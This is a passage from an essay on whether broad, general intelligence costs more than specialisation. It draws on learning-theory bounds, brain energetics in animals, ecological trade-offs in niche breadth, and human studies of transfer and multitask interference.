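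These bounds compare the system with the single best predictor for the whole sequence, but a generalist may face one domain after another. The same derivation covers this case if every possible schedule for switching between the original predictors is treated as a predictor. With 1,024 original predictors, 10,000 symbols and ten switches, the bound is the logarithm of the number of schedules, about 221 bits, or 0.02 bits per symbol. Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth's fixed-share algorithm (1998) comes within a few bits of that while running only the original 1,024 predictors, if the developer knows roughly how often the domain will change.

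Choosing one model from many also adds little risk of overfitting. Goldblum and colleagues use a standard bound, for independent examples, on the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data. The bound grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the bound is 1.2 percentage points for a single candidate and 2.2 points for 1,024 equally weighted ones. Goldblum and colleagues also found that picking the best of many learning algorithms on held-out data caused little overfitting in practice.

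None of this fully answers the objection in the comments under Armstrong's post that these methods combine predictors working on the same problem. Switching lets the domain change over time, but the specialists must still all make the same kind of forecast, and each forecast must be scored soon afterwards. A project in which a negotiator and an engineer must act on each other's results meets neither condition.

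### How long a general program has to be

A developer could instead write one program that learns everything. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, studied how long such a program must be in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). By his definition, a predictor learns a sequence if all its predictions are right from some point on. He proved that a predictor that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity must be about that complex itself.

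To prove this, take any predictor and write a second program that runs it and always outputs the opposite of what it predicts. The predictor gets every symbol of the second program's output wrong, and the second program is only slightly longer than the predictor. An n-bit predictor therefore fails on some sequence whose complexity is barely more than n bits, so learning every sequence up to complexity n takes a program of about n bits.

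This rules out a short, elegant program that learns everything, but a general predictor can still be short relative to the number of sequences it learns. There are almost 2^(n+1) programs of up to n bits, and Legg showed that a predictor only slightly longer than n bits can learn every endless sequence they produce. Program length again grows with the logarithm of the number of things to learn. A specialist that stored one n-bit program would be about as long as this generalist. But the generalist would be hopelessly slow, and Legg's theorem sets no limit on running time. He also proved that beyond some level of complexity, mathematicians cannot prove that any particular predictor is this powerful, even though such predictors exist.

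### Universal intelligence and AIXI

Legg and Marcus Hutter extended the idea from predicting to acting in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They defined the intelligence of an agent π as:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has about one in a million.

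Universal intelligence is therefore an odd measure of breadth. An agent gets the same credit for a given gain in one 10-bit environment as for that gain in each of 1,024 20-bit environments. It could score well by mastering very simple environments and still fail at medicine or plumbing, which take far more bits to describe. The weights also depend on the programming language, and Lattimore and Hutter note that the choice of language can matter a lot for short descriptions, which get most of the weight.

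Hutter's AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience, weights each by its simplicity, and chooses the action with the best expected result over all of them. In effect, it hedges among infinitely many specialists. With unequal weights, the extra loss from hedging in the derivation above becomes −log2 of the best predictor's starting weight, so a mixture that uses AIXI's weights incurs at most K(μ) bits of extra prediction loss in environment μ.

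No computer can run AIXI. To find the simplest program that fits some data, a computer would have to determine which shorter programs would eventually produce the data and which would run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do this. AIXI shows that unlimited breadth is a coherent idea, but we can't use it to measure how much computation breadth requires, because no finite amount is enough to run it.

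### The time it takes to search

In 1973, Leonid Levin described a general problem-solver, now called Levin search, that a computer can run on problems whose proposed answers it can check. It runs all possible programs side by side and gives each program of L bits about 2^(−L) of the time. If some program of L bits solves the problem and checks the answer in t steps, Levin search finds the answer in about 2^L × t steps.

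A specialist that already has the program needs only t steps. If those steps take a millionth of a second, Levin search takes about one second for a 20-bit program and about 40 quadrillion years for a 100-bit program. For a fixed program, the ratio between the search's time and the specialist's stays the same however large the problem becomes. In theory, Levin search is therefore as good as the best program up to a constant factor, but in practice that factor can make it far too slow to use.

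This is the time one method takes, and a cleverer general method might take less. The formula also shows how learning can shorten the search. If a system already has most of a solution and has to find only the last 20 bits, the search is short. Each bit of useful knowledge halves the search time, which is positive transfer in its simplest form.

Planning is also hard in the worst case. In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (1994), Tom Bylander studied problems in which the world is a list of yes-or-no facts, and each action requires some facts to hold and changes others. He proved that deciding whether any plan reaches a goal is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size. Almost all computer scientists believe that no fast method solves every case of such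 a problem. The result holds even when each action requires only two facts and changes only two.

Some plans are also extremely long. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The rules fit in a few lines, but with 64 discs the shortest solution has about 1.8 × 10^19 moves.

The difficulty of planning has less to do with breadth than Goldfeder and colleagues' argument against generality suggests. A specialist in the Tower of Hanoi has to make as many moves as a generalist. A broad planner can also keep fast methods for easy families of problems, such as stacking blocks in a given order, and give up on the rest. Bylander's theorem rules out a planner that is both universal and fast, but a planner could fall well short of universal and still cover more domains than a person.

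People make planning manageable partly by ignoring most of what they perceive. In *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, Majeed (2021) studied agents that similarly plan with a compressed description, or abstraction, of their history. Majeed proved that such agents can act optimally in a huge set of domains if they have suitable abstractions. The proofs take the abstraction as given, so they don't show how much computation it takes to find one.

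### What a generalist has to remember

Several theorems from 2026 concern a more limited resource, the information a system keeps. According to *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, a generalist text predictor can match every specialist only if it keeps apart every pair of situations that at least one of the tasks distinguishes.

For example, suppose there are four equally likely documents, with one about law and one about sport in each of French and Italian. One task is to identify the language and another is to identify the topic. A specialist in either task needs only two internal codes, but a generalist needs four. If the generalist has only three, it must merge two documents, perhaps the two French ones. It then has to guess the topic of every French document, and so loses an average of half a bit of information per question on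 the topic task. A topic specialist with the same three codes would lose nothing. If both tasks had been to identify the language, two codes would have been enough for the generalist as well. The extra memory that breadth requires therefore depends on how many new distinctions each added task requires.

The theorem covers ordinary language models and mixture-of-experts models, as long as their weights stay fixed. It also implies that no prompt can separate two situations if a model's fixed weights treat them identically under every prompt. But the theorem assumes a finite number of situations and a decoder that uses the codes optimally. It describes the best possible predictor and does not show that training would find it.

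*Optimal Multitask Representations Under a Rate Constraint* describes how the comparison changes as memory grows. Nicholas Stiles and Gregory Wornell proved that a specialist can beat a generalist on a whole mixture of tasks when the system keeps few bits about each input, but that the generalist wins when it keeps many. Take the earlier example of a specialist that encodes three of an input's features and a generalist that encodes all twelve, and suppose that the specialist's three account for 60% of the tasks. If signal and noise are equally strong, the paper's formulas give these average losses:

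| Bits kept per input | Specialist's loss (bits) | Generalist's loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| 6 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| 12 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 48 | 0.20 | 0.003 |

The specialist's loss never falls below 0.20, because it stores no information about the other nine features. On its own three features, its loss is always lower than the generalist's, and the generalist needs four times as many bits to match it. Breadth in this model therefore requires a fixed multiple of memory per input, equal to the total number of features divided by the number the specialist encodes.

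The best way to divide the bits can also change with the budget. Stiles and Wornell give an example with one common task that needs moderate precision and one rare task that benefits from much finer precision. As the budget grows, the larger share of the bits should move from the common task to the rare one. In one extreme case, every training objective in the class they studied leaves a loss more than 5.67 times the best possible at one or the other of two budgets. The gap is much smaller when the signals are weaker. For signals up to twice as strong as the noise, one fixed objective stays within about 16% of the best at every budget. These results assume bell-shaped (Gaussian) data, and the budget limits what the system keeps about each input, not the number of parameters.

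An agent that acts also has to remember which domain it is in. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves that when domains look the same at some point but require different actions there, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in all of them must have different memories at that point. Suppose every good strategy passes through the point, the right action is worth one unit more than the wrong one, and discounting reduces that difference to 0.9. An agent within 0.09 of the best possible score must then have memories whose distributions differ by at least 0.8, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap.

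Yamin and colleagues tested this in a small simulated maze, where a corridor leads to a fork and the up and down controls are secretly swapped in some episodes. Always choosing the same arm gives a 50% chance of success. A network that received only its current position and goal succeeded 19% of the time, because contradictory training at the fork kept it from settling on either arm. Networks with some memory of their earlier steps succeeded 75% to 88% of the time, and a network without memory always succeeded when its input included whether the controls were swapped.

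The researchers then tried to read the state of the controls from the networks' internal activity. They did no better than chance when an agent first reached the fork, but if the network had memory, they succeeded at least 97% of the time after the agent had tried an arm and returned. Breadth therefore required some exploration as well as memory, because the agent had to make a trial move that a specialist in either version of the maze could have skipped.

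Telling domains apart takes little memory. If 1,024 domains each require a different action at the same fork, a perfect agent needs at least 1,024 distinguishable memory states, which fit in 10 bits. Storing the skills for those domains could take far more memory, and the theorem does not limit that amount. A second theorem shows that a memory that can predict the value of certain test goals well enough also contains an approximate model of what each action does nearby. This theorem also concerns only what the memory contains, so it leaves open how many parameters the agent needs to use it.

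### Which costs the theorems bound

When specialists already exist and make comparable forecasts, the theorems show that not knowing which one to trust adds at most about the logarithm of their number to the prediction errors. The theorems also set a minimum for memory, since a generalist must keep every distinction that its tasks require. Neither result is enough to predict how many parameters a neural network needs, because that depends on how much the skills have in common and how compactly training stores them.

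The results on **computing** do not show that a broad system must do more work per answer than a narrow one. Levin's formula gives the amount of computing needed by a single search method, and Bylander's theorem applies to specialists in hard problems as much as to generalists. A system that recognised the domain straight away and ran only the right specialist would need little extra computing, though it would still have to store all the specialists.

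For **data**, the main guarantees are about choosing between existing models. Training a thousand specialists could take a thousand data sets or far fewer, depending on how much the specialists share. *From Generalist to Specialist Representation* (2026) gives conditions under which a learner can find the part of a general representation that matters for a particular task. But its guarantees hold only as the amount of data grows without limit, and the paper lists limited data as an open question.

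The theorems above put no bound on the resources needed to coordinate specialists that do different kinds of work, because the hedging results assume that every specialist makes the same kind of forecast. They also do not cover energy use, which depends on the chip or brain that does the computing.

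## What large brains and broad niches cost animals

Much of what biologists know about the cost of intelligence concerns energy. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest, as *Exceptional Evolutionary Divergence of Human Muscle and Brain Metabolomes* notes, although it makes up only about 2% of the body's weight. In someone who burns 1,500 kilocalories a day at rest, that is 300 kilocalories a day, or about 15 watts.

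A brain's energy use rises in proportion to its number of neurons, according to *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*. The paper argues that great apes, which eat raw food, do not have enough hours in the day to feed both a very large body and a very large brain.

### The expensive-tissue hypothesis

The human brain is three times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet the two species use similar amounts of energy at rest per kilogram of body weight, according to *The Expensive-Tissue Hypothesis in Vertebrates*. In 1995, Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed that the gut, which also uses a lot of energy, had shrunk as the brain grew, so the body's total energy use stayed the same. The human gut is small for a primate of our size. *Testing the expensive-tissue hypothesis' prediction of inter-tissue competition* explains that they thought changes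 in diet quality had made a smaller gut possible.

If brains and guts compete for energy, species with large brains for their size should have small guts. Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler (2011), in *Energetics and the evolution of human brain size*, tested this prediction on 100 species of mammal, 23 of them primates. After adjusting for fat-free body mass, they found no trade-off between the size of the brain and that of the gut or any other organ that uses a lot of energy. Large-brained species did tend to carry less fat. The researchers argue that large brains and fat reserves are alternative protections against starvation, though a species can have both if the fat does not hamper its movement too much.

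A pattern across mammals cannot rule out a trade-off in the human line. In Live Science's *Costs of 'Expensive' Human Brain Still Up For Debate*, Aiello praised the new data but thought the explanation could combine a smaller gut with body fat, ways of moving and other factors. *Comparative support for the expensive tissue hypothesis* reports that among the cichlid fish of Lake Tanganyika, species with larger brains have shorter guts. The trade-off therefore seems to occur in some groups of animals but not as a general rule.

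Later measurements cast doubt on the premise that human energy use had stayed the same. *The Homo erectus Female Revisited* describes the method, in which a person or an ape drinks water containing heavy forms of hydrogen and oxygen. The hydrogen leaves the body only in water, while the oxygen leaves in water and carbon dioxide. The difference between the rates at which they leave shows how much carbon dioxide the body produces, and so how much energy it uses.

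With this method, Herman Pontzer and colleagues found that humans use 400 to 820 more kilocalories a day than other great apes, after adjusting for body size and activity, according to The Scientist's *Study: Faster Metabolism Boosted Human Brains*. Even 400 kilocalories is more than the 300 that the whole brain uses in the example above, so using more energy overall could have met the brain's extra needs. Isler suggested in National Geographic's *Did humans trade guts for brains* that human ancestors also saved energy by growing slowly and walking on two legs.

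### Breeding guppies for larger brains

Comparisons between species cannot show that a larger brain causes the losses that go with it. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues therefore bred guppies for large or small brains and looked at what else changed (*Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy*, 2013).

*The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency* describes how researchers bred guppies for larger and smaller brains. They started with three separate groups of 75 pairs. Because weighing a guppy's brain requires dissecting the fish, they let each pair breed at least twice before killing the parents. They calculated how much heavier or lighter each brain was than expected for the fish's length, and added the two parents' scores. In each group, offspring of the top quarter of pairs founded a large-brained line and offspring of the bottom quarter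 founded a small-brained one. The researchers then repeated the selection, breeding from the offspring of the 30 most extreme pairs.

After two generations, brains in the large-brained lines were about 9% heavier, relative to body size, than those in the small-brained lines. The researchers then trained females to find food using the number of symbols on a card, two or four, and the large-brained females learned better. But the large-brained lines had smaller guts, by about 20% in males and 8% in females, and produced 19% fewer offspring in their first clutch. The follow-up study found that large-brained females grew more slowly when young and did not digest food more efficiently to make up for their smaller guts.

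The benefit for learning is less certain than the physical changes. Susan Healy and Candy Rowe disputed the interpretation of the number test, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended it in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014), in *A larger brain confers a benefit*, then found that large-brained males learned their way through a maze to a female faster. But *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* found no such advantage in 96 females when the rewarded choice kept switching. Those fish came from the seventh generation, and by the fifth the lines already differed by 15.4% in brain size and 11.9% in number of neurons. In National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, Aiello was also wary of extending the results to other animals and called for similar work on mammals such as mice.

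Kotrschal and colleagues changed the size of the guppies' brains but not how many kinds of problem the fish had to solve, so their experiment measures the drawbacks of a larger brain rather than those of breadth. A larger brain could make an animal better at one task or let it learn several, and the extra neurons need energy in either case. To measure the drawbacks of breadth, a researcher would have to keep brain size the same, breed one line for a single task and another for many, and compare the two on the single task. Armstrong's worry was about how little a generalist achieves with given resources, which the guppy experiment didn't test.

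### Jack of all trades, master of none

Ecologists have studied breadth more directly through a species' niche, the range of foods, hosts and conditions it can use. The main question is why generalists, which can use more resources than specialists, have not replaced them. *The problem of mediocre generalists* traces this question to early models by Richard Levins. These models assumed a trade-off, in which adapting to one environment reduces success in another.

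*Species matter for predicting the functioning of evolving microbial communities* models the cost of generalism in microbes. Each microbe divides a fixed amount of enzyme between foods, and its growth on a food is proportional to E^a, where E is the share of enzyme for that food and a is the cost of generalism. A generalist that splits its enzyme equally between two foods grows half as fast on each as a specialist does on one if a is 1, and a quarter as fast if a is 2. If a were below 1, the generalist would gain more on the second food than it lost on the first. In Armstrong's toy model, the same effort yields a score of 100 in one ability or 10 in each of three, which implies an exponent of about 2.1, ignoring the specialist's floor of 5 in the other two.

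Some experiments do find a trade-off. In *Experimental evolution of specialization by a microsporidian parasite*, Legros and Koella (2010) let a parasite evolve on one of four mosquito lines, on a mixture of all four, or on the four in turn. After 13 generations, the specialists infected their own line best and the other lines worst, while the generalists did moderately well on all of them.

Cooper (2002), in *Long-term experimental evolution in Escherichia coli*, examined twelve populations of bacteria that had lived on glucose for 10,000 generations and had tended to lose the ability to use other foods. This loss doesn't prove that keeping the ability would have slowed their growth on glucose, because bacteria that never meet another food can lose the ability to use it through harmless mutations.

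Douglas Futuyma and Gabriel Moreno's 1988 review of ecological specialisation is a standard reference for the idea that a jack of all trades is master of none. *Effective specialist or jack of all trades*, a study of a crop pest, cites it for that idea. But in *Evolvability Costs of Niche Expansion*, Bono, Draghi and Turner cite the same review, and Rees Kassen's 2002 review of evolution experiments, to support their claim that convincing evidence for such trade-offs as a general explanation has been hard to find. They conclude that the jack-of-all-trades model has consistently failed to match the evidence.

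The main example is phi-6, a virus that infects bacteria. Most mutations that let it infect a new host made it grow worse on its original one, but a few had almost no effect or even improved its growth there. One such mutation can produce a generalist with no measurable loss. Generalists that start with a loss can later acquire mutations that compensate for it.

Bono and colleagues propose a different disadvantage, that generalists adapt more slowly. Suppose a mutation gives a virus a 4% advantage on one host and makes no difference on others. A specialist on that host gets the full advantage, but a generalist that does a quarter of its reproducing there gets an average of only 1%, so the mutation spreads more slowly. The generalist can then fall behind specialists whose hosts are also evolving. In one experiment, specialist viruses could move to a new host through at least nine different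 mutations in several genes, while generalists had only one or two, in a single gene.

Nobody had tested the full hypothesis directly when Bono and colleagues proposed it, and they warn that trade-offs that matter in the wild may not appear in a stable laboratory. *Fluctuating selection facilitates the discovery of broadly effective but difficult to reach* supports a related possibility in yeast, that forms that do well in many environments can evolve but are hard to reach. Their rarity would then be due to that difficulty and would not show that they perform badly.

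### General ability in other animals

A broad niche doesn't require intelligence, since even a virus can have many hosts. To study mental breadth, researchers give the same animals several different kinds of test and look for a general factor, as psychologists do with people. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reviewed this research, and the table gives four of the results. The last column shows the share of variation in scores that the first factor would explain under the usual method of analysis if the scores were uncorrelated.

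| Animals | Tests | Variation explained by the general factor | Share with no correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 241 mice | 5 | 38% | 20% |
| 30 rhesus macaques | 6 | 48% | 17% |
| 16 New Zealand robins | 6 | 34% | 17% |
| 11 bowerbirds | 6 | 44% | 17% |

The bird results are weak because chance correlations in a sample of 11 or 16 birds can push the share of variance explained well above 17%. The evidence from mice is much stronger. The standard tests range from telling smells apart to finding a platform in a water maze, and mice with high general scores also did better on separate tests of reasoning. One analysis of 106 chimpanzees found no general factor, but another study of 99, with a slightly different set of tests, found one.

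Burkart and colleagues think general ability is harder to evolve than modules, processes specialised for one kind of problem. A general learner has to decide what to pay attention to, choose among a huge number of possible responses, respond quickly enough, and find solutions that work beyond the immediate situation. A module that makes an animal flee from a moving shape in the sky handles all of these problems at once. Burkart and colleagues suggest that evolved preferences and social learning make general learning manageable. For example, a young animal that follows its mother doesn't have to test every possible food itself.

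They also suggest that general processes may need disproportionate amounts of brain tissue, which would connect the cost of breadth to the cost of large brains. Their evidence for this is thin. In one study, rats with heavier brains had higher general scores, but the researchers had created the differences in brain size by exposing some rats before birth to a chemical that stunts brain growth. The chemical could have impaired performance on every test, so the result doesn't show how much tissue general ability requires in a healthy brain.

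Critics objected to inferring general intelligence from correlated scores. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argue in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution* that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction, not a trait that evolution could act on. Arden and Zietsch (2017) make a similar point in *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*. This objection applies to the macaques, whose general scores fell with age. If ageing harms many separate abilities, older monkeys will do worse on every test even if no single ability underlies them all.

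Other critics questioned the review's concepts. In *Domains of generality*, Buskell and Halina argue that the review uses "general intelligence" in several senses that are not equivalent. In *Of mice and men, nature and nurture, and a few red herrings*, Hauser (2017) rejects what he sees as the review's starting assumptions, including that theories of mind must be either modular or general and that modules are inflexible.

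*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out that a general factor is also a poor measure of an individual's breadth, in both animals and people. If every mouse in a colony solved every test perfectly, their scores would not vary and no general factor would appear. A colony of much less capable mice could show a strong general factor because some were healthier than others. The animal studies therefore offer some evidence that abilities vary together, but they do not measure how much performance an animal loses by having a wider range of abilities.

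### Which of these costs could apply to machines

Several of the costs in animals come from having a body. An ape must forage for its brain's energy, while a developer can buy more electricity. The language model Qwen 3 32B used 2,192 joules for an average reasoned reply, enough to run a 15-watt brain for about two and a half minutes. Isler and van Schaik, in *How Humans Evolved Large Brains*, suggest that differences in brain size among primates may mostly reflect how well each species can avoid the costs of a larger brain. If so, we can learn little from the size of animal brains about how large a machine could usefully be.

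Birth and childhood also impose limits on animals that AI systems don't face. A human baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, and Martin and Isler's *The Maternal Energy Hypothesis of Brain Evolution* proposes that the energy a mother can supply before weaning limits the growth of her child's brain. Children then grow slowly for years, and each has to learn nearly everything from scratch. A developer can train a model once and copy it, which spreads the cost of broad training over all the copies.

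Other constraints could carry over to machines. A machine that learns generally must also choose what to attend to and what to try. Interference between tasks resembles the way most of the phi-6 mutations harmed the virus's growth on its original host. But a developer, unlike evolution, can add training and decide how to divide it among domains. Slower adaptation may be the easiest of these constraints to miss, because a generalist could match specialists on today's tasks and still take longer to learn the next one.

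## Human experiments on transfer, interference and general ability

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests have little in common. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* describes this pattern, called the positive manifold, as one of the most replicated findings in psychology. The pattern seems to show that people have a general ability that works in many domains. Yet training people in one skill hardly changes their performance in distant domains.

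The two findings are compatible because the correlations describe differences between people, while training changes one person. People with long arms tend to have long legs, but lengthening someone's arms would not lengthen their legs.

### How psychologists extract a general factor

Charles Spearman proposed a general factor in 1904 to account for these correlations. The table below uses invented numbers to show the calculation for three tests.

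| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Arithmetic | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Visual puzzles | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

A psychologist rescales the scores so that each test has a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, which makes the total variance 3. In the simplest method, the psychologist then finds the weighted combination of the tests that captures the most variance. Here the three tests get equal weights, and the combination has a variance of 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. The general factor therefore accounts for 67% of the total variance. If the tests were uncorrelated, it would account for 33%.

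Psychologists normally use more tests, and the correlations are often lower. If ten tests all correlate at 0.4, the general factor accounts for 1 + 9 × 0.4 = 4.6 out of 10 units of variance, or 46%. In large sets of human tests, it usually accounts for about 40% to 50%. The rest comes from narrower abilities and measurement error.

### Three explanations of the general factor

The most direct explanation is that every test draws on one common resource. *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* notes that Spearman thought of this resource as mental energy and that later researchers suggested mental speed. If half the variance in each of the three tests came from this resource and the rest from an ability specific to that test, every correlation would be 0.5, as in the table.

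Tests could also correlate because they use overlapping sets of processes. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* traces this idea to Godfrey Thomson, who proposed it in 1916. Suppose the mind has six unrelated processes, numbered 1 to 6. Vocabulary uses processes 1, 2, 3 and 4, arithmetic uses 3, 4, 5 and 6, and visual puzzles use 1, 2, 5 and 6. Any two tests share two of their four processes, so every correlation is again 0.5, even though no process contributes to all three tests.

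Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway developed a modern version called process overlap theory. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, it holds that test questions draw on several processes, some specific to a domain and some domain-general (used in many domains), and that no single process is necessary for every question. The domain-general processes include updating working memory, the small store that holds information while a person uses it. *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* explains that a person can make up for a weak domain-specific process by using others from the same domain, but cannot make up for a weak domain-general process. One such weakness could therefore lower scores on many tests.

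Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a third explanation in 2006, called mutualism, in which abilities reinforce one another as a person grows up. A larger vocabulary might make it easier to learn reasoning, and better reasoning might make it easier to work out what new words mean. Suppose three abilities have unrelated natural limits, and each ends up at its own limit plus a fifth of the level of each of the other two. The correlations between the abilities are again exactly 0.5.

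These three imaginary minds work very differently but produce the same table and the same general factor. This supports the critics' objection to the animal studies, that correlated scores alone cannot show that a general problem-solver exists. Even if the scores depend on a common resource, that resource might not be a general problem-solver. Mental speed, for example, might improve many specialised processes without solving any problem itself, much as a faster chip speeds up every program on a computer. The same caution applies to general factors in AI benchmark scores.

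Data on how abilities grow can help separate the explanations. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* followed 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. People with better vocabulary at the start made larger gains in reasoning, and people with better reasoning made larger gains in vocabulary. A mutualism model fitted these changes better than a model with a single general factor or one based on investment theory, in which people use their reasoning ability to acquire knowledge.

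Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the same pattern in 227 children aged 6 to 8. Their simulations showed that if the rival models had been correct, data of this kind could have favoured them. But neither study assigned anyone to vocabulary training, so an unmeasured factor, such as good teaching, could have contributed to the gains in both vocabulary and reasoning.

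As with the animals, positive correlations do not show that breadth comes without trade-offs. Richer people tend to have both larger houses and more expensive cars, even though anyone who spends more on one has less left for the other.

### Does training in one skill improve others?

Psychologists distinguish near transfer, between closely related domains such as algebra and geometry, from far transfer, between loosely related ones such as algebra and Chinese. Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher on cognitive tests than people who do not play. Playing chess may raise these scores, which would be far transfer, or people with high scores may be more likely to take up chess and keep playing.

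*Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) combined the results of experiments on children and young adolescents to test whether training causes the difference. Some compared the trained children with a passive control group, which did nothing special. Others used an active control group, which did another new activity, so that both groups might expect to improve. The table gives the average benefit in standard deviations.

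| Training | All comparisons | Passive controls | Active controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.34 | – | 0.10 (one study) |
| Music | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

A benefit of 0.34 standard deviations would put the average trained child ahead of about 63% of untrained children, while a benefit of 0.03 would put the child ahead of 51%. Nearly all the apparent benefit of music and working memory training disappeared when the control group was also given an activity. But working memory training did improve performance on other memory tasks (near transfer), and by almost as much compared with active controls (0.44 standard deviations) as with passive ones (0.46).

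Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, describe a larger analysis that also covered video games and exercise games, and included adults. It combined 14 earlier meta-analyses with a total of 21,968 participants. The average far-transfer effect was 0.12 before corrections. It was 0.00 when the researchers included only comparisons with active control groups and corrected for publication bias. The estimates for different kinds of training ranged from −0.03 to 0.02, and chance could account for all of that variation. The corrected estimate for chess rests on only three samples, so it is much less reliable than the one for working memory.

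These results fit a theory that Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth proposed in 1901. As *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* explains, the theory holds that transfer depends on how many features two domains share. Strong chess players recognise tens of thousands of meaningful arrangements of pieces, but this knowledge is of little use in algebra.

One reply from defenders of cognitive training is that Jacky Au and colleagues found no meaningful difference between active and passive control groups, which would undermine the view that expectations explain the benefits. Gobet and Sala object that Au's team's analysis included overlapping sets of studies and mixed near transfer with far transfer. Their own analyses found little or no placebo effect for near transfer, so mixing the two could hide a placebo effect in far transfer.

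A group of 48 researchers, including Shawn Green, argued that training programmes differ too much to be usefully treated as a single category. Gobet and Sala answer that the measured effects vary no more than chance would produce. This is a good answer for the programmes they analysed, but it cannot rule out that a new programme would work. *Investigating the Impact of a Musical Intervention on Preschool Children's Executive Function*, for example, argues that music education might still strengthen learning mechanisms that many domains share.

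Other researchers suggest that training helps some people even if the average effect is near zero. Gobet and Sala reply that if the average is exactly zero and some people gain, training must harm others, which seems implausible. But the average may not be exactly zero. The 2017 estimate for working-memory training has a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.15. If one child in five gained half a standard deviation and the rest gained nothing, the average would be 0.10, which is inside that interval. The larger analysis makes a benefit of this size less likely.

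The lack of far transfer does not refute mutualism. In the example with three abilities, a lasting improvement in one would eventually raise each of the others by a quarter as much. Near transfer of 0.44 would then produce far transfer of about 0.11, but only if the training permanently raised the underlying ability and the other abilities had time to grow. Most training programmes are fairly short, so they are a weak test of effects that might build up over years of schooling.

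### Why people struggle to do two things at once

Holton and colleagues measured interference between rules that people learned one after the other. Interference also occurs when someone tries to do two tasks together. In a 1975 experiment by L. H. Shaffer, after a little practice, people could type a text they saw while repeating words they heard. But they found it almost impossible to type the words they heard while reading the text aloud, even though both combinations used the ears, eyes, mouth and hands.

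Musslick, Saxe and colleagues, in *On the Rational Boundedness of Cognitive Control*, attribute the difference to shared representations, internal patterns that several tasks use. Repeating speech requires a representation of sounds, and copying text requires a representation of spelling, so the two tasks do not compete. Taking dictation means turning sounds into spelling, and reading aloud means turning spelling into sounds. These tasks compete because each needs both representations, but for different words.

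*Efficiency of learning vs. processing* (Sagiv, Musslick and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple case with three inputs (colour, shape and texture) and three responses (speaking, pressing a key and pointing). Pairing each input with each response gives nine tasks, such as saying the colour or pointing according to the shape. Nobody could do more than three of these at once without using the same input or response twice.

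In a network with shared representations, the three tasks that use colour all rely on one representation of colour, and the same is true for shape and texture. Suppose the network has to say the colour while pressing a key for the shape. It activates its representations of colour and shape, along with both responses. But each representation connects to every response, so the voice and the hand each receive information about both colour and shape. The two tasks interfere with each other, so the network has to do them one at a time.

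A network can avoid this problem by learning a separate representation for each of the nine tasks. The representation for saying the colour then connects only to the voice, and the one for pressing a key to report the shape connects only to the hand. The network can do three tasks at once, but it has more to learn.

| | Shared representations | Separate representations |
|---|---|---|
| Representations to learn | 3 | 9 |
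| Tasks the network can do at once | 1 | 3 |
| Relative training time | 1 | 1.7 |

The training times come from a formula that Musslick and colleagues derived for a simplified network. With shared representations, practice on any of the three colour tasks also improves the representation that the other two use. Sharing therefore speeds up learning by a factor equal to the square root of the number of tasks that share an input, here √3, or about 1.7.

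A larger network can't necessarily run more tasks well at once. Musslick and colleagues describe simulations by Samuel Feng and others in which the best number of tasks to run together levelled off as the network grew. That number depended mainly on how much the tasks overlapped.

Musslick and colleagues also tested whether sharing itself causes the trade-off, by training networks whose starting weights favoured shared representations to different degrees. When tasks used the same input features, networks more strongly biased towards sharing learned faster but did worse when performing two tasks at once. When the tasks had no input features in common, sharing gave no clear benefit for learning but still made it harder to perform two tasks at once. *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (2020) found a similar trade-off in deep convolutional networks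 learning more complex tasks.

### Testing the model on people

Musslick and colleagues then tested 21 people with colour words, such as "green" printed in red, that appeared at different places on a screen. In one condition, people named the print colour while pressing a key for the word's position. In another, they named the print colour while pressing a key for the word itself. The model predicts that the second combination will be harder, because people will learn the key for each word through the representation they already use for reading. Activating that representation would also prompt them to read the word aloud, which interferes with naming the colour.

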